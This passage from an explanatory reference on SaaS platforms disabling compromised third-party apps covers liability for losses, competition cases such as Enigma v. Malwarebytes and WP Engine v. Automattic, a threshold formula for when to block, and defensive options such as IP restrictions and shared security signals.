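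Salesforce might then try to pass the cost on to its customers, who promise to cover outsiders' claims arising from their data, or to vendors, who promise to cover claims arising from their apps. Neither promise applies if the claim arises from Salesforce's own breach, so the parties would probably end up arguing again about whether its safeguards were as good as it had promised.

A platform risks almost nothing under its contracts by blocking an app, but it could lose a large amount by waiting. That incentive is good in the first hours of an attack but bad later, because the platform also owes almost nothing for extending the block by another week. Under its standard terms, Salesforce owed nothing for the weeks that Gainsight's PX customers waited after CrowdStrike had cleared the product.

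### Who should bear the loss?

A common approach in law and economics, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, places a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Under this approach, the losses from a theft and from a mistaken block would fall on different parties.

The vendor is usually the one that should pay for a theft, because it stores the tokens, decides how long to keep them and controls the systems the intruder breaks into. But a small vendor can't compensate hundreds of customers, and one that expects a breach to bankrupt it has less reason to spend money on preventing one.

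The platform can prevent some thefts more cheaply than any vendor. Salesforce could cancel every token that has gone unused for a year, which would protect all customers, including those of careless vendors. It can also detect misuse that a vendor or an individual customer would miss.

Vordan (2026), a security assessment, argues that Salesforce leaves customers with work they lack the skills to do. It points out that the most useful tools for detecting these thefts come with Salesforce Shield, an add-on that can cost up to 30% of a customer's existing Salesforce spending. This criticism is fair because Salesforce is poorly placed to blame customers for missing thefts when it charges extra for the tools to detect them. But better logs would not have saved ConnectWise's customers, who had only hours to react.

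Customers can still take some precautions more easily than anyone else. They know which apps they no longer use, and they can keep passwords out of support tickets. If a thief gets in through an app that a customer forgot about years ago, it seems fair for that customer to bear part of the loss.

The loss from a mistaken block is harder to assign, because a vendor with no breach could have done little to prevent the block. Customers can prepare a manual fallback, but they can't shorten the block. The platform chooses how many products to disable and when to restore them, so it can avoid the unnecessary part of the loss at the lowest cost.

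The main objection to making the platform pay is that it might hesitate to block an app. In the example, if Salesforce had to refund the vendor's fees from the first minute of a block, the block would cost it $50,000 a day. An employee deciding at 2 a.m. might ask for more evidence or wake a manager before acting. In an attack as fast as the one on ConnectWise's customers, the intruder could reach most of the tenants in the meantime.

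Salesforce could instead pay nothing for the first three days and pay for the rest if the vendor is cleared. In the example it would owe $850,000 for the remaining 17 days, about 1.4% of what those 500 customers pay it in a year. That probably wouldn't discourage an urgent block. But it would give Salesforce a reason to readmit the app on the third day, perhaps before anyone knew whether it was safe.

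A better rule would start the payments once an outside investigator has cleared the app and the platform has the findings. If that happened on day 12 of the example, Salesforce would owe $400,000 for the last eight days. It would owe nothing for acting quickly or waiting for the facts, only for being slow to lift the block. If the vendor caused part of the delay, as Gainsight may have done by moving PX to a new package, the platform should pay less.

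This would leave customers and vendors with the losses from the investigation itself. A marketplace could spread those losses through a small fund. Salesforce, for example, already takes a percentage of sales made through its payment system. Careful vendors might object to paying for careless ones, so the fund should pay out only when investigators clear the product.

Compensation could also encourage vendors to report suspected breaches early. Salesforce requires them to report unauthorised access promptly, but a vendor that does so risks an indefinite block of all its products, with no payment even for those that were never compromised. A vendor that is still unsure whether anyone broke in therefore has a strong reason to keep investigating without telling Salesforce. It would have less to fear from reporting early if it knew that the platform would restore its unaffected products soon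 after an investigator cleared them, and pay for any further delay.

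## Competition law and blocks made in the name of security

Salesforce's and Google's contracts give a vendor almost no way to challenge a block. Competition law might offer a way if the platform used security as a pretext for harming a rival. Salesforce sells its own tools for planning sales emails and calls, which compete with the Salesloft product it disconnected for ten days. Microsoft sells a backup service for Microsoft 365, so if it had disabled ConnectWise's backup app on 15 October, some of the affected customers might have switched to Microsoft's.

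Outsiders can't easily tell whether a platform blocked an app for security or used security as a pretext. The platform holds the logs, and it may have a good reason not to publish them while an intruder is still active. If investigators later clear the app, that shows the platform was wrong but not that it acted in bad faith. American courts have begun to deal with this problem in two long lawsuits.

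### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell software that finds malicious programs on computers. For their first eight years as competitors, neither flagged the other's products, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (Schroeder and Rawlinson, 2019). In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users didn't seem to like. Its software immediately began warning users about Enigma's two most popular products and, according to Enigma, quarantining them.

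Malwarebytes said that Enigma's products used deceptive tactics to scare people into downloading them. Enigma said the products were harmless, and that Malwarebytes had rewritten its criteria to take Enigma's customers. In 2017 Enigma sued for false advertising, deceptive business practices and interference with its customer relationships, but it made no antitrust claim.

Malwarebytes relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. Part of that section protects companies that block, or help users to block, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Congress mainly wanted to let companies offer parents pornography filters without fear of lawsuits. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit had ruled that makers of security software could also use this protection. The trial court took that to mean Malwarebytes could block anything for any reason,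 and dismissed the case.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Schroeder held that the law doesn't protect blocks "driven by anticompetitive animus", meaning a wish to harm a competitor. She reasoned that one of the law's stated aims is to preserve competition online, and that people who install security software don't expect it to hide useful products from them to hurt a rival. But the majority rejected Enigma's argument that the law covers only material similar to pornography or violence. It thought that spam and malware could also count as objectionable, so a company that blocks a program because it seems harmful should keep its protection.

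In dissent, Rawlinson argued that the law contains no exception for competitors and that only Congress could add one. That is a fair reading of the words "otherwise objectionable". But the law has separate provisions for a company's own blocking and for the tools it gives users, and the first requires the company to act in good faith. A platform that disables an app itself would probably have to rely on that provision, so its motive would matter even on Rawlinson's reading.

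The Ninth Circuit decided only that Enigma's allegations were enough for the case to continue, not that Malwarebytes had set out to harm a rival. Almost any vendor could make the same allegation against a platform that sells a competing product, so even a block made in good faith could lead to years of litigation.

### Can "threat" be a false statement?

The trial court then dismissed the case again, mainly because it considered Malwarebytes' labels opinions, which can't be false. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed that decision as well. It held that calling a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat" is, for a security company, closer to a factual claim, which a court can test, but that the vaguer label "potentially unwanted program" is not a factual claim.

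The law professor Eric Goldman strongly disagreed in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*. He expected the trial court to dismiss the case a third time if it came back. He noted that no court had yet decided whether a threat warning is commercial speech, the only kind the false-advertising law covers. His concern for security is reasonable, because a company that risks a trial over every warning may warn people less often.

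By June 2024, Enigma and Malwarebytes were arguing about commercial speech in the trial court. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, reports that Malwarebytes also defended its labels by pointing to its published criteria. Malwarebytes said a reasonable customer who read its definitions of "threat" and "malicious" wouldn't conclude that Enigma's software was malware.

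A platform can avoid most of this risk by describing what it saw. If Salesforce writes that someone used an app's tokens from unfamiliar addresses, it can support the statement with its logs even if the vendor is blameless. Apple's warning about Charlie Monroe's apps was untrue, and Microsoft's violation label for disabled apps would be misleading if the vendor had only been breached. A vendor would still have to show that such a label was commercial speech, which would be difficult if the platform had nothing to sell in place of the app.

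### WP Engine v. Automattic

WordPress is free software that runs more than 40% of websites. Site owners add features with plug-ins, which they usually install and update through WordPress.org. Matt Mullenweg, who co-founded WordPress, controls that site and also runs Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting. WP Engine sells competing hosting and makes several popular plug-ins, so it depended on a site controlled by the head of a rival to distribute them.

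The *Order re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes how the dispute between Automattic and WP Engine began. In September 2024 Automattic demanded 8% of WP Engine's revenue under a trademark licence, payable in cash or in staff time spent on WordPress. WP Engine refused. On 24 September it lost the ability to publish updates to its own plug-ins on WordPress.org. The next day Mullenweg also cut off websites hosted by WP Engine, so their owners could no longer use their control panels to install or update any of the more than 50,000 plug-ins on WordPress.org, even to fix security flaws.

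Mullenweg restored access on 27 September and blocked it again on 1 October. WP Engine used those few days to build its own way of delivering updates, but it still couldn't publish to WordPress.org, and its copy of the plug-in directory could fall behind the original.

WP Engine first learned of the security flaw at the centre of the later argument on 4 October, ten days after the first block, when Automattic notified it of a vulnerability in Advanced Custom Fields. This WP Engine plug-in had more than two million active installations. Automattic disclosed the vulnerability publicly the next day. Mullenweg predicted that millions of sites would abandon the plug-in. WP Engine released a fix on 7 October, but because of the block it had to send it to an Automattic employee to upload.

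On 12 October Mullenweg took over the plug-in's page on WordPress.org. He renamed the plug-in Secure Custom Fields, listed WordPress.org as its author and removed the links to WP Engine's paid version. The page kept the original's reviews and installation count. Sites with automatic updates switched to the new version.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did Automattic commit open source theft?* quotes the announcement, in which Mullenweg said on behalf of the "WordPress security team" that the new version would "remove commercial upsells and fix a security problem". He later told the court that WP Engine's fix had been incomplete. Even if it was, WordPress.org could have completed the fix without changing the plug-in's name or removing a competitor's sales links.

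### The injunction

On 10 December 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ordered Automattic and Mullenweg to restore WP Engine's access within 72 hours and return control of the plug-in's page. The order lasts until judgment after a trial.

She rejected the argument that Mullenweg had acted for public safety. WP Engine's executives had said the flaw was minor and that they fixed it well within the usual time, and the new plug-in had displayed the old one's reviews as its own. She also pointed out that the defendants had taken these steps against WP Engine "and no other competitor".

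WP Engine showed that it was losing business. Requests to cancel rose by 14% in late September and 17% in early October, compared with most of September. Its sales staff had expected 533 new accounts or upgrades in September and got 200. The judge didn't require WP Engine to post a bond, because restoring access would cost the defendants so little.

The order is limited evidence about competition law because the judge based it on WP Engine's claim that the defendants had interfered with its customer contracts, and she didn't assess the antitrust claims. Her finding on security relied partly on statements by WP Engine's executives, and a trial could examine the flaw more closely.

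The order also permits real security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed WordPress.org to keep protecting its site under procedures and policies that existed on 20 September 2024, before the first block. I think this is a good test for any platform, because a rule it wrote before a dispute with a vendor is much harder to dismiss as a pretext than one it wrote afterwards. Malwarebytes would have been in a stronger position if it had flagged Enigma's products under its old criteria.

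### Where the WP Engine case stands

In September 2025 the judge dismissed the antitrust claims but gave WP Engine permission to amend them, Courthouse News reported. The claims failed because WP Engine hadn't properly defined the market Automattic allegedly dominated, according to Search Engine Journal's *WP Engine Vs. Automattic*. In *legal win* (2025), a post on his blog ma.tt, Mullenweg celebrated that the claims were "knocked out".

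WP Engine's *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) again accuses the defendants of monopolisation, and on 24 September 2026 the judge let all four antitrust claims proceed. Two of the four concern tying, according to Search Engine Journal's *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*. WP Engine alleges that the defendants used their control of WordPress.org to pressure people not to deal with the company. For two months in 2024, for example, anyone logging in to WordPress.org had to tick a box saying they had no affiliation with WP Engine.

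The same ruling dismissed a claim of computer extortion (Koenig, 2026, *WordPress Parent Ducks Extortion But Not Antitrust Claims*). All seven of the defendants' counterclaims, including several for trademark infringement, survived at least in part. The judge has decided only that WP Engine's antitrust allegations would be enough to support its claims if it could prove them.

In July 2026 WP Engine also asked the court to penalise the defendants for allegedly failing to preserve records. Mullenweg had posted on X about using the messaging app Signal with disappearing messages. *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026) reports that in October the judge hearing the request called the post "admittedly problematic" but was leaning towards refusing the request because he saw too little to find that anyone had destroyed evidence.

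### The European rules

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. A gatekeeper must let people install outside apps on its operating system and let outside developers use the same system features as its own products. It may take security measures only if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them, so it would struggle to defend disabling an app if a less restrictive measure would have worked.

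These rules barely apply to business app marketplaces. By the end of 2025 the Commission had designated Microsoft for Windows and LinkedIn, but not for Microsoft 365 or Entra. It had designated Google for Android and the Play store, among other services, but not for Workspace, and it hadn't designated Salesforce. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to add Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and aimed to finish in about a year. Adding Microsoft's cloud would impose some other duties on Microsoft, but the security allowance would still apply mainly to operating systems.

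The EU's platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, deals more directly with explanations. A marketplace that suspends a seller's product must give the seller specific reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before closing a seller's whole account, but can skip notice if the law requires faster action, if national law recognises an overriding reason, or if the seller has repeatedly broken the marketplace's terms. It can withhold its reasons only if the law forbids giving them, or if it is closing the account for repeated violations. All but small marketplaces must also handle complaints, and restore the seller promptly if they reverse the decision.

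A rule like this would have helped Salesloft, which learned little about why Salesforce had disabled its sales product. But the regulation covers only marketplaces where businesses sell to consumers, and Salesforce's essentially serves only businesses. Google's Workspace Marketplace may be partly covered, because people with personal accounts can install some of the apps. Even there, the duty clearly applies to delisting an app, but less clearly to revoking its tokens.

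In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, while keeping some provisions for a transitional period. The repeal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. A vendor that wants to rely on the regulation should check whether the repeal has taken effect.

The EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position matters more for business platforms, because it applies to any dominant company. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened its platform to outside developers may break the law by refusing an app, but can justify the refusal if the app would endanger the platform's security. A vendor cut off by Salesforce could use this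 ruling, but would first have to prove that Salesforce is dominant. The case also concerned an app that Google had never admitted, not one it removed during an attack.

### Applying the tests to an emergency cut-off

None of these rules prevents a platform from blocking an app during a real attack. But under them the platform's reasons matter afterwards, because a court may compare what it did with what it knew. The table compares the two for Salesforce's blocks and the WordPress.org block.

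| Block | Evidence when it began | What it covered | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Known thefts with Drift's tokens | One app | No published conditions; still blocked months later |
| Salesloft's sales product | No misuse found; same owner as Drift | The vendor's other products | Lifted after ten days, following Mandiant's review |
| Gainsight | Gainsight's tokens used from unfamiliar addresses | All the vendor's apps | Main product back after 20 days, some others later |
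| Klue | Known theft, which Klue seemed to have stopped | One app | No published conditions |
| WP Engine | No security problem reported until ten days later | The vendor, its customers' sites and later its affiliates | Paying Automattic, according to WP Engine |

Salesforce's decisions to begin these blocks look easy to defend. The wider Salesloft block is the most open to challenge because Salesforce sells a competing product, but the unexplained theft at Salesloft gave Salesforce a reason to act. A court might find Salesforce's long silence about Drift harder to accept.

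Records made at the time would help an honest platform more than anything it wrote later. The employee who orders an urgent block can take a few minutes to save the relevant logs and note what they show, which products the block covers and why a narrower one wouldn't work. The platform should also keep the staff's chat messages. It can withhold the details from the public during the attack but could show them in confidence to the vendor's outside investigator, who could then say whether the evidence was real.

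The platform also needs to treat its own apps the same way. If someone stole a credential for one of Salesforce's own sales tools, Salesforce could reasonably keep the tool running only if it would let an outside vendor's tool keep running in the same situation. The two cases may differ, since a platform can inspect and repair its own systems much faster than an outside vendor's. But it should apply the same conditions to both, and an outside vendor that meets them should get its access back.

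A platform's sales staff can undermine a good security case for blocking an app. In the WP Engine dispute, one of Automattic's hosting services offered deals to WP Engine's customers during the block, and an employee of Automattic's online-shop business emailed one of them. A platform that blocks a competing app should stop its salespeople from using the block to win that app's customers. This is harder with backups, because customers who lose their backup service may urgently need another. Microsoft could offer its own service free for the length of the block, with no commitment to stay. This would protect customers without Microsoft gaining much from the shutdown.

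### What remains unsettled

The law is hardest to apply when a platform has good evidence of a theft and also wants a rival offline. The Ninth Circuit denied protection to blocks driven by a wish to harm a competitor, but it didn't say how large a part that wish must play. I think a block should stand if the platform would have imposed the same block on an app it didn't compete with. A court could separately ask whether the platform would have lifted the block sooner for that app.

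American antitrust law is also unclear about when a platform must keep dealing with a competitor. Companies are generally free to refuse, but courts are letting some challenges proceed when a platform withdraws access it used to give. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York allowed monopolisation claims against Meta to go forward, including one that it ended a rival photo app's access to an Instagram feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Fend Off Social Networking Services Monopoly Claim* (2026). Like the latest WP Engine ruling, that decision considered only whether the allegations were sufficient for the claims to continue, not whether they were true.

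A vendor on a business platform would also have to define a market that the platform dominates, which WP Engine failed to do at its first attempt. The weighing of harm to each side could be another obstacle. The judge counted it in WP Engine's favour that WordPress.org distributes free software to the public, but Salesforce holds its customers' private records and so has a much stronger reason to control who can access them.

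Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue don't mention any competition claim over Salesforce's blocks in their public notices, though they might not have disclosed a confidential complaint to a regulator there. Gainsight and Klue had a reason to avoid a dispute, since they needed Salesforce's approval to reconnect their apps.

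## How sure must a platform be before it acts?

A platform is rarely certain that an app is compromised when it disables it, and a court reviewing the block looks at what the platform knew at the time. Disabling an app that turns out to be safe causes customers a needless outage, but waiting for proof may give an intruder hours to copy data. Certificate authorities must act by fixed deadlines, whereas app platforms have to weigh these two risks each time.

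How sure a platform should be before it switches off an app depends on how much harm would come from switching off a safe app or leaving a dangerous one running. It also depends on how quickly the platform can restore an app that turns out to be safe.

### A simple threshold

The formula below is this reference's own illustration, not an industry rule. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the app is compromised.
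- *L* is what an hour of continued misuse costs all customers together.
- *D* is what an hour without the app costs them.
- *t* is the number of hours the platform needs to find out for certain.
- *r* is the number of extra hours it needs to restore the app after finding it clean.

The platform can disable the app now, or wait *t* hours and disable it only if the check confirms a compromise. If the app is compromised, it will be off for repairs after the check either way, so the repairs don't affect the comparison.

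| | If the app is compromised | If the app is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Disable now | D × t | D × (t + r) |
| Wait for the result | L × t | Nothing |

On average, disabling now costs pDt + (1 − p)D(t + r), and waiting costs pLt. Disabling now is therefore cheaper when

p > D(t + r) / (Lt + Dr)

This requires *L* to be greater than *D*. If an hour of outage does as much harm as an hour of theft, the threshold reaches 100%, and the platform should always wait for the result.

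Suppose misuse does 20 times as much harm per hour as an outage, and the check takes 12 hours. If the platform can restore a clean app immediately, it should disable the app whenever the chance of compromise is above 5%. If restoration takes 24 hours, the threshold is about 14%. If it takes 240 hours (ten days), the threshold is about 53%. The table also includes an app that customers depend on more heavily (L = 5D) and one they would hardly miss (L = 100D).

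| Time to restore a clean app | L = 5D | L = 20D | L = 100D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 43% | 14% | 3% |
| 240 hours | 84% | 53% | 18% |

Researchers in automated network defence have found similar rules. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) weighs the harm from an intrusion against the harm from stopping it, and proves that for a single server, no strategy beats the best threshold rule. A platform with thousands of tenants is much more complicated, so the proof only loosely supports using a threshold there.

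### Why slow restoration matters so much

Slow restoration harms only clean apps, and most of the apps a platform disables on weak evidence will be clean.

Suppose a platform receives 100 alarms, each with a 10% chance of being real. For each app, an hour of outage costs customers $1,000 and an hour of misuse costs them $20,000. If the platform leaves every app running during a 12-hour check, the ten real compromises cost customers $2.4 million. If it disables every app at once and restores the clean ones as soon as the check ends, the outages cost $1.2 million. If the clean apps take another ten days to return, the total rises to $22.8 million, almost all of it from the 90 false alarms.

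Restoration times do vary this much. Salesforce readmitted Salesloft's sales product a day after Mandiant reported that it was separate from Drift, while Gainsight's PX customers waited 23 days after CrowdStrike cleared the product. With a 23-day delay, the threshold in the main example would be about 71%.

The platform controls much of this delay. It can keep the old grants, so that customers don't have to approve the app again, and have staff ready to read the investigators' findings. These preparations let it act on weaker evidence next time. A platform that knows its own review will take weeks has a good reason to wait for stronger evidence before disabling an app.

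### Putting a number on the suspicion

An alarm can be wrong most of the time even if it rarely goes off for a clean app, because real compromises are rare. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 apps, and an intruder is misusing one of them. The platform's software catches that one and also flags ten clean apps. A flagged app has a 1 in 11 chance of being compromised, or about 9%. In the main example, that is enough to justify a block that the platform can undo immediately, but not one that takes a day to undo.

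A second sign can greatly raise the chance that an app has been compromised. Suppose requests from an unfamiliar network accompany 90% of real thefts and 10% of false alarms. If the flagged app shows them too, the chance of a compromise rises to about 47%, which is well above the 14% threshold but below the 53% one.

These figures are invented, but such signs exist. Help Net Security reports that the address behind the main run of ConnectWise sign-ins had been used to guess passwords at four law firms on 13 and 14 October. A platform that had marked the address as hostile would have had a second reason to be suspicious when it was used to sign in as a backup app.

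### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that losses build up at a steady rate while the app stays connected, but many thefts are over quickly. The intruder had apparently finished with Drift's Salesforce tokens before anyone revoked them. A block then protects customers only against the intruder's return, so *L* may be much lower than the size of the theft suggests.

In a fast attack, the threshold also depends on when the platform notices. Suppose that in the main example all the damage happens in the first two hours, and the platform notices after one. A block can then prevent only half the loss, and the threshold for an app that takes 24 hours to restore rises from 14% to 25%. The platform needs better evidence as the attack goes on because there is less damage left to prevent. For attacks as fast as the one on ConnectWise's customers, the platform would do better to have software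 act on the early signs.

The check may also end without an answer. Gainsight's investigators never learned how the thief got the tokens, and after the Cloud Backup theft ConnectWise couldn't tell whether the intruder had entered any particular customer's Microsoft 365 tenant. A platform therefore has to decide in advance how long it will keep a block if it can't establish whether the block is needed.

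The platform's costs differ from its customers' costs. Its contracts leave it almost no liability for an outage, while a large theft can bring lawsuits and put off buyers. Suppose it bears a tenth of the cost of a theft but only a hundredth of the cost of an outage. For the platform, misuse then costs 200 times as much as an outage, and its threshold for disabling an app that takes ten days to restore falls from 53% to about 10%. It would disable many apps that its customers, taken together, would prefer it to leave alone. A platform that earns commission on an app might instead be reluctant to disable it.

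*L* and *D* are totals for all customers, and individual customers can be far from the average. If restoration takes 24 hours and the chance of compromise is 20%, a customer whose losses resemble the L = 100D column should want the block, while one in the L = 5D column should want to stay connected.

### Should the customer decide?

That difference is the best argument for leaving the choice to customers. Only the customer knows how badly it needs the app at that moment. Customers also answer for the tools they choose. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare told its own customers that it was responsible for its choice of tools and for the consequences.

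Some customers have already protected themselves before a platform acts. The same intruder targeted Okta and Zscaler through Drift, and CyberScoop reports that Zscaler lost customer and company data while Okta's defences stopped the attack. Salesforce's later block on Drift probably caused Okta disruption with almost no benefit.

But customers can't use what they know about their own needs if they hear about a theft too late. Cloudflare learned of its loss six days after the data was copied. Even a prompt warning would be little use to a small company with nobody on call at night. To use this knowledge, the platform has to collect it from customers before an attack.

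The case for a platform default is that the platform can see the pattern across tenants and act within minutes. A default protects customers with no security staff, who are the least likely to answer an urgent email. It also protects the people named in customers' records, who have no say in which apps those customers connect.

Blocking an app for every customer at once will still hurt those who depend on it most, and the platform bears little of that harm. This objection is much stronger against a block of several weeks than against one of two hours. The platform can also reduce the harm by asking administrators in advance which apps they can't do without and planning a gentler response for those customers.

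A default with exceptions agreed in advance therefore seems better than asking each customer during an attack. The platform can still take each customer's preference into account without waiting for a reply.

### Alternatives to a full block

A platform also has choices besides disabling an app or doing nothing. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares waiting, defending and resetting the whole system. In one version of the model, attempted intrusions cause no loss until one succeeds. The best policy in that version is to reset if resetting causes a small loss, to defend if resetting causes a large loss but defending causes a small one, and to wait if both cause large losses. Waiting can be best even though the model always assigns a larger loss to a successful intrusion than to either response.

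*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) describes a defender who works through a fixed list of actions, starting with the least disruptive. The last action blocks all outside access, which stops the intruder but also cuts off the organisation's clients. A platform could escalate against an app the same way, if the attack leaves time for more than one step.

### Blocking unfamiliar addresses

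If a platform accepts an app's tokens only from the vendor's own IP addresses, a thief who copies them can't use them from anywhere else, and the app keeps working. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this rule the "single most important control" that defeated the stolen Drift token. Okta's *First drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says the same set of controls protected the company in the Gainsight case. Salesloft and Gainsight had both published their address ranges before the attacks, and Salesforce already let customers restrict apps by address. Many victims could therefore have protected themselves the same way, but each would have had to know about the setting and turn it on.

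An address rule misses an intruder who works from inside the vendor's systems, and a loose one also misses some outsiders. One of the two addresses the intruder used at Cloudflare belonged to Amazon's cloud, where many legitimate vendors run their apps, so a rule that allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let the intruder in from that address.

Salesforce has moved furthest towards making this standard. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required vendors in its partner programme to list their IP addresses by 11 May 2026 for any app that more than two customers use. A vendor can list at most 256 addresses, too few to cover a whole cloud provider, and Salesforce may delist or suspend an app that doesn't comply. The rule applies when the app exchanges a refresh token, so by itself it doesn't stop a thief who holds a valid access token.

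Adoption took longer than Salesforce planned. Docusign (2026), which makes software for signing documents, was still rolling out the controls in early August. The Klue theft began a month after the deadline, so either Klue hadn't adopted the rule or the rule didn't stop the thief.

The same Salesforce requirements now make a refresh token expire after 30 days without use, which would have disabled any of Gainsight's old tokens that had sat idle that long. Each refresh token also works only once, so if a thief uses a stolen one first, the vendor's next attempt fails. That failure gives the vendor an early sign of theft, but not proof, because an app that sends two requests at the same moment can also cause it.

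Microsoft still doesn't let customers set such a rule for an outside vendor's app, according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* and Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026).

Google's protection is partial. According to Google's *Protect your business with Context-Aware Access*, address rules for Google Drive also apply to background tools such as backup software, but the rules are available only to customers with certain editions. They don't restrict service accounts, which are identities for software, when those accounts call Google's programming interfaces. For outside apps that people open with their Google login, Google's *Control access to apps based on user & device context* says that Google checks the rule only at sign-in, so a session that has already started continues even if the user's address changes.

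A stronger method ties each token to a secret key held by the vendor's software, so a copied token is useless without the key. Okta recommends this alongside address rules. The method works from any address, but it also fails if the intruder can access the vendor's key.

### Removing write access or bulk export

A platform could leave an app connected but take away its most dangerous permissions. Without write access, an intruder can't delete files or change records through the app. A backup app could keep making copies with read access alone, although it couldn't restore anything.

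Removing write access doesn't stop theft, because a thief only needs to read. Removing bulk export slows a thief down, but ordinary queries can also copy data quickly. At Cloudflare, the intruder used Salesforce's bulk export tool and finished in just over three minutes. Klue's intruder ran ordinary queries and could have copied almost two million records from one tenant in 15 minutes. A platform would therefore have to limit ordinary queries too. With a limit of 100 queries an hour, the Klue intruder's script could have copied at most 200,000 records an hour.

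A thief who knows a fixed limit can stay just below it and take data over a longer period. Three days before the bulk export at Cloudflare, the intruder queried Salesforce for the tenant's request limit. A temporary limit is therefore useful mainly because it gives the platform time to finish its check.

Google lets administrators control which outside apps can reach their Workspace data, and OAuth permissions can limit an app to part of a user's account (Google's guide to app access covers both). These controls apply to one customer at a time. Salesforce, Microsoft and Google don't seem to advertise a way to remove only an app's write access for every customer at once during an attack.

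Microsoft has recently added a narrower control that addresses one of the worst problems in the ConnectWise case, where the intruder planted a credential on Huntress's app. *4 New Security Controls Added To Microsoft Entra ID Application Management Policies* (Nair, 2026) describes settings that let an administrator stop anyone from adding credentials to the apps in a tenant, including apps from outside vendors. The settings don't remove existing credentials or stop an app from reading data. An intruder who has made an app a global administrator might also be able to turn the settings off.

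### A short pause

A pause is a full block that the platform can undo almost at once. If restoration takes no time, the threshold is *D* divided by *L*, however long the check takes. In the main example, the threshold is 5%. It could be lower for a backup app, since the app can usually catch up on a few missed hours.

The main technical requirement for a temporary suspension is to keep the app's permissions and settings, as Microsoft's deactivation switch does. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026), a Microsoft product manager recommends it for "temporary suspension of suspicious applications". But the app's vendor controls that switch, and the one Microsoft controls carries a violation label, which makes it awkward to use on suspicion alone. Salesforce's terms allow temporary suspensions but don't set an end date for them.

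A pause has the same gaps as a longer block, and it can turn into a longer block by default. If the two hours end without an answer, the employee on duty will find it safer to extend the pause than to lift it. The platform could require a more senior person to approve each extension and record the new evidence for it.

Frequent false alarms would be another problem. At a threshold of 5%, as many as 19 in 20 pauses could be mistaken. An app with 20 two-hour pauses a year would be off for 40 hours, and customers might start looking for a replacement. Someone who wanted to harm a vendor could trigger a pause by using one stolen token from an unfamiliar address. A platform should therefore pause the app only for the affected tenants if the misuse seems to involve their tokens alone, and pause it for everyone only if there are signs that the thief can reach every tenant.

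### A customer override

An override lets an administrator reconnect an app that the platform has blocked. It helps customers with an unusually high *D*, who would otherwise be harmed most by a mistaken block.

Salesforce lets customers override one of its routine restrictions. In September 2025 it began stopping most users from connecting apps that their administrator hadn't installed. AutoRABIT's *Preparing for Salesforce Connected App Usage Restrictions*, a guide from a vendor of software development tools, explains which permissions exempt chosen users and advises giving them only to trusted accounts. According to the guide, connections made before the change will keep working, so the restriction doesn't protect against tokens that a thief has already stolen.

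Salesforce offered no such override when it blocked Drift and Gainsight. That was reasonable while Salesforce had signs of real theft, because a hurried administrator may click through a warning without reading it, and an intruder with administrator rights could use the override too.

An override would be safer with conditions. The platform could let a customer reconnect the app only from the vendor's usual addresses, with read-only access, for 24 hours at a time. A company recovering its files would also need write access, which a person at the platform could approve separately. Some risk would remain, but the customer would be accepting it knowingly and mostly for its own data.

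### Sharing security signals

So far, each platform has had to find out for itself that a vendor was compromised. Google cut off Drift Email eight days after the first revocation at Salesforce. Gong could search for Klue's intruder because Klue sent it four addresses. An automatic warning could reach every platform within seconds.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, finalized three specifications in September 2025 that provide the technical basis for this. The Shared Signals Framework sets out how one company sends security notices to another. The other two, CAEP and RISC, define the notices, such as a message that a session should end.

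Companies have begun to use these standards. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) describes the first tests of the final versions between companies, at a conference in California that October. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google as the most recent large adopter, after Apple, IBM, Okta and others. It doesn't name Salesforce or Microsoft as adopters. Tulshibagwale helps to lead the standards work and was chief technology officer of a company that sells products based on the standards, so the account may be optimistic.

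The companies still need to agree on the details. Tulshibagwale and Deshpande (2026), in *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, drafted a common list of features that senders and receivers must support. Reviewers asked for changes, and in September the working group agreed to make them and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). The new review takes 75 days, so the profile couldn't become final before the end of November 2026.

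Even a finished profile would only partly fit the problem. Its core uses concern people's login sessions, such as ending an employee's access after someone steals a laptop. A platform that finds a compromised vendor instead needs to warn that every customer's connection to the app may be unsafe. Continuous access evaluation doesn't solve this, because Microsoft lists only organisations' own apps as supported.

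Faster warnings would also spread mistakes faster. If Salesforce wrongly reported an app and five platforms blocked it automatically, the vendor could lose most of its business in a minute.

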